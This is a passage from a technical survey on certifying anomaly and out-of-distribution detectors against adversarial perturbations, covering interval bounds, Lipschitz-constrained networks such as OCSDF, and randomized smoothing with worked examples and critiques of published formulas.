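As in the sensor example, this limit can be too high because different submodels may reach their worst errors on different inputs, while a real attack has to use a single input. To measure this loss, Böing and colleagues also construct a lower limit. A submodel's worst input usually lies at a corner of its perturbation set, where every feature has moved up or down by the full $\epsilon$. For each feature, they take a majority vote among the submodels that use it and move the feature in the winning direction. The ensemble's score on the resulting input is the lower limit. On 20 MNIST test inputs, the relative gap between the two limits was always less than 2%, so the split loses very little on these inputs, although no theorem guarantees this elsewhere.

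When the upper limit exceeds the threshold, the researchers remove the submodel with the largest worst-case error from the detector, recompute the limit and repeat until it falls below the threshold. Suppose three submodels have worst-case errors of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.25, and the threshold is 0.15. The limit is $\sqrt{(0.0025+0.01+0.0625)/3}$, about 0.158, which is too high. Removing the third submodel lowers the limit to about 0.079, so the input is certified.

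In their MNIST experiment, the ensemble had 1,000 submodels with 32 pixels each. Certifying one input this way left 856 submodels and almost the same AUC, and the researchers could have removed more than half before the AUC dropped severely. Removing submodels for one input also lowered the limits for other normal inputs, which suggests that the same few submodels raise the limits for many inputs. The method cannot certify an input if even the best submodel's worst-case error exceeds the threshold.

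The certificates cover only normal inputs, whereas GOOD and ProoD certify anomalous ones, and the procedure doesn't prevent evasion. If the operator keeps the old threshold, removing the submodels with the largest deviations may make evasion easier, because it could also lower the scores of anomalies. The stable AUC doesn't rule this out, since AUC doesn't depend on the threshold and the study measured it on unaltered data. On unlabelled inputs, the procedure could also certify a missed anomaly, because it would treat an anomaly that scores below the threshold as an input to protect.

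Böing and colleagues compared DEAN with RandNet, an ensemble of larger networks, and DeepSVDD, a single network, on eight datasets with 10 to 561 features. Verification time for RandNet and DeepSVDD rose steeply with the number of features, and RandNet timed out on the largest dataset. DEAN's verification time stayed roughly constant because each submodel receives a fixed number of features and processors can verify the submodels in parallel. DEAN also needed the smallest reduction in its score limits to become robust, while RandNet's limits relative to its threshold were more than 100 times as high. Part of that difference comes from the proof, since the solver's measure of error fits DEAN's score better than RandNet's. Average AUC on clean data was 0.910 for RandNet, 0.889 for DEAN and 0.883 for DeepSVDD.

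### What verifiers reach in 2025 and 2026

General-purpose verifiers have improved a good deal since these detectors appeared. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe a yearly contest in which each task consists of a network, a set of allowed inputs, a condition on the output and a time limit. A tool must either prove the condition or find an input that violates it. An anomaly detector fits this format easily because its condition is a single inequality between score and threshold, whereas a classifier needs a comparison with every other class.

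α,β-CROWN, which combines linear relaxations with branch and bound on graphics processors, won in 2025. NeuralSAT, which borrows its search strategy from logic solvers, came second. The rules allowed at most six hours for each set of tasks, or 3.6 minutes per input for a set of 100. That is fast enough for testing a detector before use. But at the same rate, 10,000 payments could take up to 25 days on one machine, so a bank could not certify live traffic this way unless most cases were easy. IBP needs only one pass through the network. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe the 2026 round, in which the organizers again ran all tools on standard hardware.

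A better verifier is not enough to certify every network, as *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* showed for image classifiers in 2026. The paper reports results for a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network trained only against attacks, with perturbations limited to 2/255. The network had a clean accuracy of 88.7% and an attacked accuracy of 72.4%, but α,β-CROWN verified none of the first ten test images when given 1,000 seconds for each. A second network of the same design, trained on a mixture of attacks and IBP bounds, had a clean accuracy of 79.2%, an attacked accuracy of 68.4% and a certified accuracy of 65.1%. The change in training lowered clean accuracy by 9.5 points but made most of the robustness provable.

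Loose IBP bounds work better in training than tighter ones. The paper cites two findings that help explain this. Tighter relaxations make the training objective discontinuous and harder to optimize, and training with IBP produces networks on which the intervals stay narrow from layer to layer. Meinke and colleagues found something similar with their CIFAR-10 detector. Its certified AUC came within 1.4 points (on a scale of 100) of its AUC under attack, so a stronger verifier could hardly have improved on IBP. They also report that stronger verification of a detector trained without IBP gave much weaker guarantees than GOOD, which suggests that how a network is trained can matter more than which verifier is used.

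Larger perturbations remain difficult to certify against. At 8/255, the 2026 method has a certified accuracy of 35.8% on CIFAR-10, and SortNet, a special architecture that limits how fast the output can change, has 40.4%. These figures are for classifiers with certificates around normal images, so they are not forecasts for anomaly detectors. They suggest that using score bounds to protect against false alarms would reduce clean performance more than GOOD's and ProoD's protection against evasion does, because a detector would also need tight bounds around normal inputs. The certified time-series detectors that Liu and colleagues published in 2026 rely on random noise instead of score bounds.

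Any of these proofs also depends on the correctness of the program that computes it. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a correct one, and when two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must produce the input that causes it. A wrong claim of safety may go unnoticed if no tool finds a counterexample. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) examined certifiers for another type of network, called globally robust, and found that earlier implementations could issue false certificates in circumstances that an adversary could exploit. They then wrote a certifier and formally proved the program correct.

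## Proofs from limiting how fast the score can change

Interval bounds and solvers need a new calculation around every input. A proved limit on how fast the score can change holds everywhere at once, so a detector can certify an input in the same run that scores it. A score $f$ is $L$-Lipschitz if

$$|f(x)-f(x')|\le L\,\|x-x'\|_2\quad\text{for all } x \text{ and } x'.$$

If $L=1$, a change of $\ell_2$ length $e$ moves the score by at most $e$. To change the decision, the adversary has to move the score from $f(x)$ to the threshold $\gamma$. The certified radius is therefore

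$$R(x)=\frac{|f(x)-\gamma|}{L}.$$

For an anomaly, the guarantee covers only perturbations smaller than this radius, because a score equal to $\gamma$ raises no alarm. The four-point detector's score $|x|$ is 1-Lipschitz, so its certified radii are the distances of its scores from the threshold. The corresponding formula for classifiers divides the gap between the two highest class scores by $\sqrt2L$, as the tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains. The $\sqrt2$ appears because the adversary can lower one class score while raising the other, so the formula for a detector with a single score omits it.

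### Building the limit into the network

Ordinary feed-forward networks have a Lipschitz constant too, but *LiST* (2026) notes that computing it exactly is NP-hard. The product of the layers' constants is an easier substitute to compute. ReLU has a constant of 1. For a layer of weighted sums, the constant is the largest singular value of the weight matrix, the greatest factor by which the layer can lengthen a vector.

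The product can be much too high, as it is for the two-sensor network. The first layer has a constant of 2 and the final sum has a constant of $\sqrt2$, so the product is 2.83. But the score is $|x_1-x_2|$, whose true constant is only $\sqrt2$, or 1.41. The example input scored 0.05, which is 0.25 below the threshold, so its certified radius is 0.177 with the true constant and 0.088 with the product. The adversary in that example could change both readings by 0.1, an $\ell_2$ length of 0.141, so only the true constant certifies the input. In a deep network, such overestimates multiply from layer to layer.

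Orthogonal layers prevent this. A square weight matrix $W$ is orthogonal if $W^\top W=I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. It rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length, so all its singular values are 1, and so is the product over any number of such layers. An ordinary training step would destroy this property. Béthune, Novello and colleagues (2023), in *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, therefore train an unconstrained matrix and convert it into an orthogonal one each time the network runs. The conversion repeats the step

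$$W\leftarrow W\big(I+\tfrac12(I-W^\top W)\big),$$

which turns each singular value $\sigma$ into $\sigma(3-\sigma^2)/2$. A singular value of 0.5, for example, becomes 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999 in four steps.

The function between the layers also affects the size of the certificates. ReLU never exceeds the limit, but it sets negative numbers to zero, which can make the score change more slowly than the limit allows and the certificates smaller than necessary. GroupSort instead divides the numbers into small groups and sorts each group in descending order, which keeps all the values. With GroupSort, a tiny network can compute the four-point score exactly. The first layer turns $x$ into the pair $(x,-x)/\sqrt2$, GroupSort puts the larger number first to give $(|x|,-|x|)/\sqrt2$, and the last layer subtracts the second number from the first and divides by $\sqrt2$. The result is $|x|$, which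 has a slope of 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero. Brau and colleagues point out that ReLU networks with the same limit on their layers cannot represent $|x|$ at its full slope.

### One Class Signed Distance Function

Béthune and colleagues use such a network in One Class Signed Distance Function (OCSDF), an anomaly detector whose score approximates a distance. Let $\mathcal X$ be the region that normal inputs occupy and $\partial\mathcal X$ its boundary. The signed distance is

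$$S(x)=\begin{cases}\ \ d(x,\partial\mathcal X), & x\in\mathcal X\\ -d(x,\partial\mathcal X), & x\notin\mathcal X.\end{cases}$$

$S$ is a normality score, so $-S(x)$ is the anomaly score. $S$ is 1-Lipschitz because moving an input changes its distance to the boundary by at most the distance moved. An adversary limited to small changes can therefore disguise only anomalies that are already close to normal.

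The true region is unknown, so a 1-Lipschitz network $f$ has to learn the distance from examples. Normal inputs have the label $y=1$ and artificial anomalies, called negatives, have $y=-1$. Training minimizes the hinge Kantorovich-Rubinstein loss

$$\lambda\max\big(0,\,m-yf(x)\big)-yf(x).$$

The first term penalizes any input whose score is not at least a margin $m$ on the correct side of zero, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The second term rewards high scores for normal inputs and low scores for negatives. In an ordinary network, this reward would drive the scores towards infinity. In a 1-Lipschitz network, the scores can only spread until the slope reaches 1, which is the slope of a distance. Béthune and colleagues prove that if the negatives fill the search space except for a gap of $2m$ around the normal region, the best possible $f$ equals $S+m$ on both the normal inputs and the negatives.

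Real training only approximates this optimum. Poor training makes the certificates small, but they remain valid because the network's construction guarantees them. *1-Lipschitz Neural Distance Fields* (2024), a paper on geometric shapes, warns that a 1-Lipschitz function can greatly underestimate the true distance, and uses the same loss to counteract this.

Uniformly random points make acceptable negatives, since real data occupy a negligible part of a high-dimensional space. However, most of these points lie so far from the normal region that they do little to locate its boundary. OCSDF therefore moves each random point $z$ towards the boundary that the current network has learned, in $T$ small steps:

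$$z\leftarrow z-\frac{\eta}{T}\,\frac{f(z)+m}{\|\nabla f(z)\|_2^2}\,\nabla f(z).$$

The gradient $\nabla f(z)$ points in the direction in which the score rises fastest, and the fraction estimates how far $z$ must move for its score to reach $-m$. The factor $\eta$, drawn at random between 0 and 1 for each point, spreads the negatives along the way to the boundary. The network then trains on normal inputs and these negatives, and the search starts again with the improved network. A negative can end up inside the true normal region, where its label is wrong. Béthune and colleagues assume that real normal inputs outnumber such negatives there by enough to outweigh the errors.

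### Certified AUC when both groups may be attacked

A Lipschitz limit also gives a certified AUC without running any attack. Let $U$ be the anomaly score of a random anomaly and $V$ that of a random normal input. The clean AUC is the probability that $U>V$. With a 1-Lipschitz score, an evasion attack of size $e$ can lower $U$ to $U-e$ at most, and a false-alarm attack can raise $V$ to $V+e$ at most. The gap between them shrinks by no more than $2e$, so

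$$\mathrm{AUC}_e\ \ge\ P(U-e>V+e)=P(U-V>2e).$$

Béthune and colleagues write this limit as an integral over normality scores. Let $F_0(t)$ be the share of anomalies with a clean normality score of at most $t$, and let $p_1$ be the density of the normal inputs' scores. A normal input with score $u$ is certain to stay ahead of every anomaly whose score is below $u-2e$. Averaging over $u$, and then substituting $t=u-2e$, gives

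$$\int F_0(u-2e)\,p_1(u)\,du=\int F_0(t)\,p_1(t+2e)\,dt .$$

The published formula has the wrong sign in $p_1(t-2e)$. This sign would move the two groups apart, so the guarantee would improve as the attack grew stronger. The reported certified AUCs fall as the radius grows, so the mistake seems to be confined to the printed formula.

For example, suppose both groups' scores are normally distributed with variance 1 and means 3 apart. The difference $U-V$ then has mean 3 and variance 2, and the certified AUC is $\Phi\big((3-2e)/\sqrt2\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. If the adversary can alter only the anomalies, $e$ replaces $2e$.

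| Attack size $e$ | Both groups attacked | Only anomalies attacked | Result with the printed sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.983 | 0.983 | 0.983 |
| 0.5 | 0.921 | 0.961 | 0.998 |
| 1.0 | 0.760 | 0.921 | above 0.999 |

GOOD's certified AUC covers only attacks on anomalies, so it belongs with the third column and is not directly comparable to OCSDF's.

Certified recall is just as easy to compute. It is the fraction of anomalies that score above $\gamma+e$. In the same example, with the threshold halfway between the two means, recall is 93.3% without an attack. Certified recall is 84.1% at $e=0.5$ and 69.1% at $e=1.0$.

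### Results on tabular data and images

On 19 tabular datasets, OCSDF had an average rank of 7.1 among 15 methods by clean AUC. Isolation Forest, an older method that isolates unusual points with random splits, came first with 4.5, and DeepSVDD had 11.2. OCSDF's AUC was 0.991 on Shuttle and 0.959 on Thyroid, but only 0.460 on Speech, where it came last. On a dataset of web connections, it averaged 0.675 with a standard deviation of 0.37 between runs, while Isolation Forest had more than 0.999. These figures slightly overstate OCSDF's performance, because the researchers tried four margins on each dataset and reported the best average. They are all clean AUCs, and the certified and attacked results are for images.

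For the image tests, the researchers treated each class of MNIST and CIFAR-10 in turn as normal and the other nine as anomalies. The mean clean AUC on MNIST was 0.955 for OCSDF and 0.948 for DeepSVDD. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.574 for OCSDF and 0.648 for DeepSVDD. The attacks used projected gradient descent, which repeatedly takes small steps in the direction that harms the score most and keeps the total change within the radius.

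| Images | $\ell_2$ radius | OCSDF, certified AUC | OCSDF, attacked AUC | DeepSVDD, attacked AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 8/255 | 0.932 | 0.932 | 0.902 |
| MNIST | 36/255 | 0.784 | 0.918 | 0.882 |
| MNIST | 72/255 | 0.575 | 0.898 | 0.845 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.531 | 0.590 | 0.544 |
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 0.384 | 0.567 | 0.284 |
| CIFAR-10 | 72/255 | 0.225 | 0.539 | 0.092 |

OCSDF's certified AUCs are averages over ten runs, while its attacked AUCs come from one run, so they aren't lower and upper bounds on the worst-case AUC of a single detector. For the digit 5 at radius 8/255, the attacked AUC (0.846) is even lower than the certified AUC (0.890), which would be impossible if both came from the same network.

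At larger radii, the certified AUC is far below the AUC under attack. Much of this gap probably arises because the certificate allows for a score slope of 1, while Béthune and colleagues report that the average slope on image data hardly exceeded 0.3. The certificate therefore overestimates the effect of most attacks. These AUCs are averages over digits with very different results. At radius 72/255, the certified AUC is 0.962 when the normal class is 0 and 0.141 when it is 2.

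On CIFAR-10, attacks destroy DeepSVDD's ranking but barely affect OCSDF's. OCSDF's stability is of little use there, because its ranking was not much better than chance before the attacks.

### What the limit costs

In principle, a 1-Lipschitz score can express almost any decision rule. *Pay attention to your loss* (2021) proves this for every two-class rule whose class regions are closed sets, using the signed distance to the boundary as the score. However, the scores of two inputs at distance $D$ can differ by at most $D$. If an anomaly lies 0.4 away from a normal input, no detector can be correct and certified on both at a radius above 0.2, because their perturbation sets overlap.

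Trained networks fall short of what is possible in principle. Orthogonality is easy to enforce in layers that connect every input to every output, but harder in convolutions, which most image networks use. Brau and colleagues note that the proof that GroupSort networks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function applies to the $\ell_\infty$ norm and is not straightforward to extend to $\ell_2$. Standard attention layers, on which transformers are based, have no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

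OCSDF's certificates are also stated in $\ell_2$ distance. Within a radius of 72/255, an adversary who changes all 784 pixels of an MNIST image equally can change each by fewer than 3 brightness levels. GOOD's MNIST certificates cover changes of up to 76 levels to every pixel at once. Béthune and colleagues consider $\ell_2$ distance often meaningful for tabular data but not for images. When they trained OCSDF on photographs of cats and tested it against dogs, the AUC barely exceeded 0.55. The method could use another norm if the limit on how fast the network's output changes held in that norm.

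Limiting how fast the score can change does not make a detector's decisions correct. On the Speech data, OCSDF's ranking is worse than random, but its certificates would still be valid.

The certificates can be false if the software underestimates $L$. The power method, a common way to estimate a layer's largest singular value, approaches it from below, so stopping early gives a value that is too low. If the estimate were 0.9 instead of 1 in each of ten layers, the product would be 0.35 and every certified radius would be almost three times too large. Brau and colleagues describe a demonstration by Tobler and colleagues in which a flawed certifier reported that a model was robust on 98.42% of MNIST test images at $\ell_2$ radius 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that radius.

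### Lipschitz detectors of 2025 and 2026

Several recent detectors rely on Lipschitz limits, but their guarantees differ greatly in strength. *Scalable, Explainable and Provably Robust Anomaly Detection with One-Step Flow Matching* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents TCCM, a detector for tabular data. TCCM trains a network $g$ to output $-z$ for every normal input $z$, and its anomaly score is the remaining error, $\|g(z)+z\|_2$. It had the best average AUC among 45 methods on 47 datasets, so its detection on unperturbed inputs appears much stronger than OCSDF's. The paper proves that the score is Lipschitz-continuous and calls the detector provably robust, but Lipschitz continuity alone doesn't provide a certified radius. If $g$ has Lipschitz constant $L_g$, the triangle inequality gives the score a constant of at most $1+L_g$, and the training objective places no limit on $L_g$. An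 operator would still need a proved bound on $L_g$, and a large bound would make the certificates useless.

*ARTA* (2026), a detector for measurements from many sensors over time, makes a weaker claim. It assumes that the score is Lipschitz in the $\ell_1$ norm (the sum of the absolute changes) and derives a limit on how far small, localized disturbances can move the score. The paper states that this analysis doesn't rely on certification guarantees.

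In *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) address the related task of detecting inputs that an adversary has altered to fool a classifier. An attack with a small budget can move an input only slightly past the boundary between two classes, so the gap between the top two class scores must be small afterwards. A detector that rejects every input with a small enough gap therefore catches every successful attack within the budget, provided that its value for $L$ is valid. For standard networks, the researchers estimate $L$ locally, so the guarantee holds only for inputs where the estimate is high enough. On a CIFAR-10 network, their detectors rejected all the successful attacks tested, and 62% to 82% of these rejections were certified.

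These guarantees come with many false alarms. At an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, one of the detectors rejected 93.6% of unaltered images. Training the classifier against attacks reduced this to 32.2%, while the detector still caught at least 99% of attacks. Zhang and colleagues accept such rates for systems in which a missed attack does more harm than a false alarm and a person or a second check can handle the rejected inputs. A bank could hardly use such a detector to screen payments, because it would hold back about a third of the honest ones.

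## Statistical certificates from random noise

Interval bounds and Lipschitz limits depend on the network's internal structure and become loose for large networks. Randomized smoothing only requires running the detector, so it works for a detector of any size or design, but its certificates hold only at a chosen confidence level and cover only the smoothed detector.

### From noisy copies to a radius

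Cohen and colleagues define the smoothed decision as the one that the original detector makes most often on noisy copies of the input. To make a copy, one adds an independent random number to each number in the input, drawn from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. If $p$ is the winning decision's share among all possible copies, the smoothed decision cannot change within the $\ell_2$ radius

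$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

$\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. A share of 50% gives a radius of zero, 84.1% gives $\sigma$ and 97.7% gives $2\sigma$.

Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a neural network, so the procedure estimates it by sampling:

1. Run the detector on a small batch of noisy copies and note which decision wins. Cohen and colleagues used 100 copies.
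2. Run it on a fresh batch of $N$ copies and count the number $K$ that produce this decision. They used 100,000.
3. Compute a lower confidence limit $\underline p$ on the decision's true share.
4. If $\underline p$ exceeds one half, return the decision with the radius $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline p)$. Otherwise abstain.

The second batch has to be fresh because a decision that wins the first batch may owe part of its lead there to luck. *Double Down on Defense* (2026), which applies smoothing to the fingerprints used for recognizing altered copies of images, writes the usual limit for step 3, named after Clopper and Pearson, as

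$$\underline p=F^{-1}_{\mathrm{Beta}(K,\,N-K+1)}(\alpha)\quad\text{for }K>0,$$

and zero for $K=0$. Here $F^{-1}$ is the inverse cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution, and $\alpha$ is the error level, the accepted chance that the limit lies above the true share. In other words, if the true share were $\underline p$, a count of $K$ or more would occur with probability $\alpha$.

The four-point detector, with its score $|x|$ and threshold of 3, shows how much sampling costs. With $\sigma=0.5$, $N=1{,}000$, $\alpha=0.001$ and vote counts equal to their expected values, the results are:

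| Input | True share $p$ | Radius from $p$ | Votes out of 1,000 | Limit $\underline p$ | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 (anomaly) | 72.6% | 0.30 | 726 | 68.0% | 0.23 |
| 4.0 (anomaly) | 97.7% | 1.00 | 977 | 95.8% | 0.87 |
| 2.7 (normal) | 72.6% | 0.30 | 726 | 68.0% | 0.23 |
| 1.0 (normal) | 99.997% | 2.00 | 1,000 | 99.3% | 1.23 |

The radii from the true shares match the inputs' distances from the threshold. Cohen and colleagues prove that they match whenever the boundary between the two decisions is flat, and it is almost flat near these inputs. The certified radii are smaller because 1,000 copies leave some uncertainty about $p$. The radius shrinks most for the input at 1.0, even though all its copies agree.

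### Why the radius holds

Suppose a share $p$ of the noisy copies of an anomaly $x$ sets off the alarm. When the adversary moves $x$ by $\delta$, the noisy copies shift by the same amount. If $\delta$ is short compared with the noise scale $\sigma$, the old and new distributions of copies overlap heavily, so $p$ should change little. The proof bounds how far the shift can reduce $p$.

As the cloud moves, points ahead of $x$ in the direction of $\delta$ become more likely, and points behind it become less likely. The ratio of new to old likelihood depends only on how far along this direction a point lies. The detector that loses the most alarms is therefore one that raises no alarm for any point beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a classical result on the best way to tell two distributions apart, uses the same reasoning.

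These silent points must make up a share $1-p$ of the original cloud, which puts the boundary at distance $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from $x$. After the move, the share of alarms is

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

For example, if $p=97.7\%$, moving $x$ toward the boundary by $\sigma$ reduces the share of alarms to 84.1%, and moving it by $2\sigma$ reduces the share to 50%, so alarms remain the majority until $x$ reaches the boundary. Any other detector with the same $p$ loses no more alarms than this for a move of the same size, so the radius is valid without any assumption about the detector.

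Cohen and colleagues also prove that $p$ alone cannot certify a larger radius, because for every longer perturbation, some detector with the same vote shares would change its decision. Certifying a larger radius requires more information about the detector, and *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses the detector's local Lipschitz continuity.

The noise is far larger than the changes it protects against. A 256 by 256 image with three colour channels has 196,608 values, so noise with $\sigma=0.125$ has a typical $\ell_2$ length of about 55. But the noise's component in the direction of the adversary's change has a standard deviation of only 0.125.

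Large noise is a problem for anomaly detectors because noisy copies of an input are unusual. A detector that has learned only clean normal inputs may raise an alarm on every noisy copy of a normal input, and the smoothed detector will then flag that input too. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their classifiers on noisy images. Another option is to remove most of the noise before the detector runs. The proof still holds because the denoiser counts as part of the detector.

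### The sampling ceiling

When all $N$ copies agree, the lower confidence limit on $p$ is $\alpha^{1/N}$. No input can therefore have a certified radius greater than

$$R_{\max}=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\big(\alpha^{1/N}\big),$$

even if the detector gives the same answer for every possible input. At an error level of 0.001, the ceilings are:

| Copies $N$ | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|
| 200 | $1.83\sigma$ |
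| 1,000 | $2.46\sigma$ |
| 10,000 | $3.20\sigma$ |
| 100,000 | $3.81\sigma$ |

Increasing the number of noisy copies from 1,000 to 100,000 takes a hundred times as much computation and raises the largest radius that can be certified by about half. A curve of certified accuracy against radius drops abruptly to zero at this limit because of the sample size, not a weakness of the detector. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* used 200 copies and calls the resulting limit conservative.

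Because the error level applies to each input separately, a bank that certifies 10,000 payments at $\alpha=0.001$ may issue up to ten false certificates on average. If the bank wants 99.9% confidence that all 10,000 certificates are valid, it can divide the error level by 10,000. This lowers the ceiling on the certified radius only slightly when there are many copies, from $3.81\sigma$ to $3.60\sigma$ for $N=100{,}000$. With 1,000 copies, the ceiling drops from $2.46\sigma$ to $2.14\sigma$.

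### Percentiles for scores without an upper limit

So far, each noisy copy has contributed a vote at a fixed threshold. An operator may also want to bound the anomaly score itself, for instance to compare several thresholds or to compute a certified AUC. Averaging the score over the copies seems the natural way to smooth it, but Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, show why this works badly. If the scores lie between $l$ and $u$ and their average over the noisy copies of $x$ is $g(x)$, the proved upper limit on the average after an attack is

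$$g(x+\delta)\le l+(u-l)\,\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}\!\Big(\frac{g(x)-l}{u-l}\Big)+\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

The limit depends on the largest score the detector could give, even if no copy near $x$ comes close to it. For an average score of 2, a lowest possible score of 0 and an attack of size $0.5\sigma$, the upper limit is 6.0 if scores can reach 100, 8.7 if they can reach 1,000 and 19.7 if they can reach a million. If scores have no maximum, there is no upper limit, because the attack might move a few copies to where the score is enormous. Many anomaly scores, including reconstruction errors and distances, have no maximum.

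Percentiles avoid this problem because a few extreme scores barely affect them. Let $h_q(x)$ be the score below which a share $q$ of the noisy copies of $x$ falls. For any number $s$, "the score is at most $s$" is a yes-or-no vote, so the earlier proof limits how far its share can move. Chiang and colleagues conclude that for every attack smaller than $r$,

$$h_{\underline q}(x)\le h_q(x+\delta)\le h_{\overline q}(x),\qquad \underline q=\Phi\!\Big(\Phi^{-1}(q)-\frac r\sigma\Big),\quad \overline q=\Phi\!\Big(\Phi^{-1}(q)+\frac r\sigma\Big).$$

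The median is the case $q=0.5$. With $r=0.5\sigma$, the median score after the attack lies between the 30.9th and 69.1th percentiles of the noisy scores before the attack. An anomaly has a certificate if the 30.9th percentile is above the threshold, and a normal input has one if the 69.1th percentile is at or below it.

| Radius $r$ | Percentiles that bound the attacked median | Fewest copies at error level 0.001 |
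|---|---|---|
| $0.5\sigma$ | 30.9 and 69.1 | 19 |
| $1\sigma$ | 15.9 and 84.1 | 40 |
| $2\sigma$ | 2.3 and 97.7 | 301 |
| $3\sigma$ | 0.13 and 99.87 | 5,114 |

The last column assumes that every copy falls on the same side of the threshold. Inputs with divided votes need more.

At a single threshold, the median score gives the same decision as the vote, since it exceeds the threshold exactly when more than half of the copies' scores do. With the median, though, one batch of scores works for every threshold. To allow for sampling error, the procedure sorts the $N$ scores and uses one ranked slightly further from the median than the percentile. With 1,000 copies, 99.9% confidence in the upper limit requires roughly the 737th score instead of the 692nd.

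Chiang and colleagues applied this method to object detectors, which draw boxes around the objects in a photograph. They used 2,000 noisy copies with $\sigma=0.25$ and a radius of 0.36. Average precision, a summary of precision and recall, fell from 48.7% for the original detector to about 32% after smoothing, and the certified value was 4.2%. An attack on the smoothed detector lowered recall by only 1.1%, so the researchers consider the certificate quite loose. But the attack estimated its direction from only five noisy copies per step, and a stronger one might have done more damage. Without denoising, the smoothed detector's average precision was only 9.5%, and the certified value was 0.4%.

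Liu and colleagues use the same combination of percentiles and denoising for their time-series detectors.

### AdvRAD: when noise covers the anomaly

Denoising can also remove the anomaly. Cao, Lin and Chen (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model*, found this with photographs of factory products that had defects such as scratches and stains. In front of an existing detector, they placed a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images. The model, trained only on defect-free products, removed defects along with adversarial changes. On the 15 product types in the MVTec AD dataset, the average clean AUC fell from 0.932 when the model added and removed the least noise to 0.630 when it added and removed the most.

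Their detector, AdvRAD, adds a moderate amount of noise to the photograph, has the diffusion model remove it in one step, and uses the difference between the result and the original as the anomaly score. The model leaves a normal product almost unchanged but repairs a defective one, so an adversary who wants to hide a defect has to prevent the repair. AdvRAD's average AUC on MVTec AD was 0.939 on clean images and 0.811 under an attack that could change each pixel value by 2/255. The same type of attack reduced the average AUCs of five other detectors to between 0 and 0.023.

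These figures are for AdvRAD without smoothing. For the certificates, Cao and colleagues run it on noisy copies of the photograph and compute a radius for each threshold. They report no certified accuracy, on the grounds that it would depend heavily on the chosen threshold. Instead, they go through all thresholds and combine the certified results into a certified AUC:

| Product | Noise $\sigma$ | Radius 0 | Radius 0.05 | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.2 |
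|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 0.125 | 0.999 | 0.978 | 0.920 | 0 |
| Bottle | 0.25 | 0.665 | 0.473 | 0.288 | 0.124 |
| Grid | 0.125 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0 |
| Grid | 0.25 | 0.996 | 0.992 | 0.982 | 0.982 |
| Toothbrush | 0.125 | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.972 | 0 |
| Toothbrush | 0.25 | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.981 | 0.917 |
| Wood | 0.125 | 0.983 | 0.940 | 0.848 | 0 |
| Wood | 0.25 | 0.960 | 0.886 | 0.792 | 0.667 |

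The bottle results illustrate the researchers' warning that strong noise can cover the features that make an image anomalous. Doubling the noise reduces the AUC for bottles from 0.999 to 0.665 before any attack, but hardly affects the AUC for grids. No noise level in the table suits both products at radius 0.2, so an operator would have to choose $\sigma$ separately for each product, using examples of its defects.

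The zeros probably come from the sampling ceiling. They occur for every product at a radius of $1.6\sigma$, while the values at $0.8\sigma$ are mostly high. Using between 30 and 122 noisy copies at an error level of 0.001 would produce this pattern. If so, more copies would turn the zeros into positive values.

If more than half of the noisy copies score above the threshold, the *median* score stays above it under every attack within the radius. The theorem behind the table is wrong because it has the *mean* in place of the median. Suppose the threshold is 3, 60% of the copies score 3.5 and 40% score 0. The mean is then 2.1, which is below the threshold even without an attack.

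The method is sound if the smoothed score is the median. Each anomaly is then scored at its lowest possible median and each normal image at its highest, so the area under the resulting curve is a lower bound on the AUC when the adversary can attack both groups. However, Cao and colleagues describe a detector that predicts with the mean, and the certified AUCs are unproven for that detector.

The certified radii are also small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a perturbation of $\ell_2$ length 0.2 spread evenly over a colour image of this size changes each value by about a ninth of one brightness level. The pixel-by-pixel attack in the same study can reach an $\ell_2$ length of 3.5, about 17 times the largest certified radius.

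### DISTRO: denoising for foreign images

Denoising does much less harm when the whole image comes from outside the normal data, because one denoising step may erase a scratch on a bottle but leaves a house number recognizable. *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Franco, Korth and colleagues, 2023) places a one-step diffusion denoiser in front of ProoD's classifier and keeps ProoD's discriminator unchanged. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, the combination, called DISTRO, had an average clean AUC of 0.987 over several collections of outliers, the same as ProoD's.

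| Measure, with CIFAR-10 as normal data | ProoD | DISTRO |
|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| Certified classification accuracy, $\sigma=0.12$ | 33.9% | 82.8% |
| AUC under $\ell_\infty$ attack, 0.01 | 0.642 | 0.832 |
| Certified AUC, $\ell_\infty$, 0.01 | 0.596 | 0.595 |
| "Guaranteed" AUC, $\ell_2$ | 0.524 | 0.890 |

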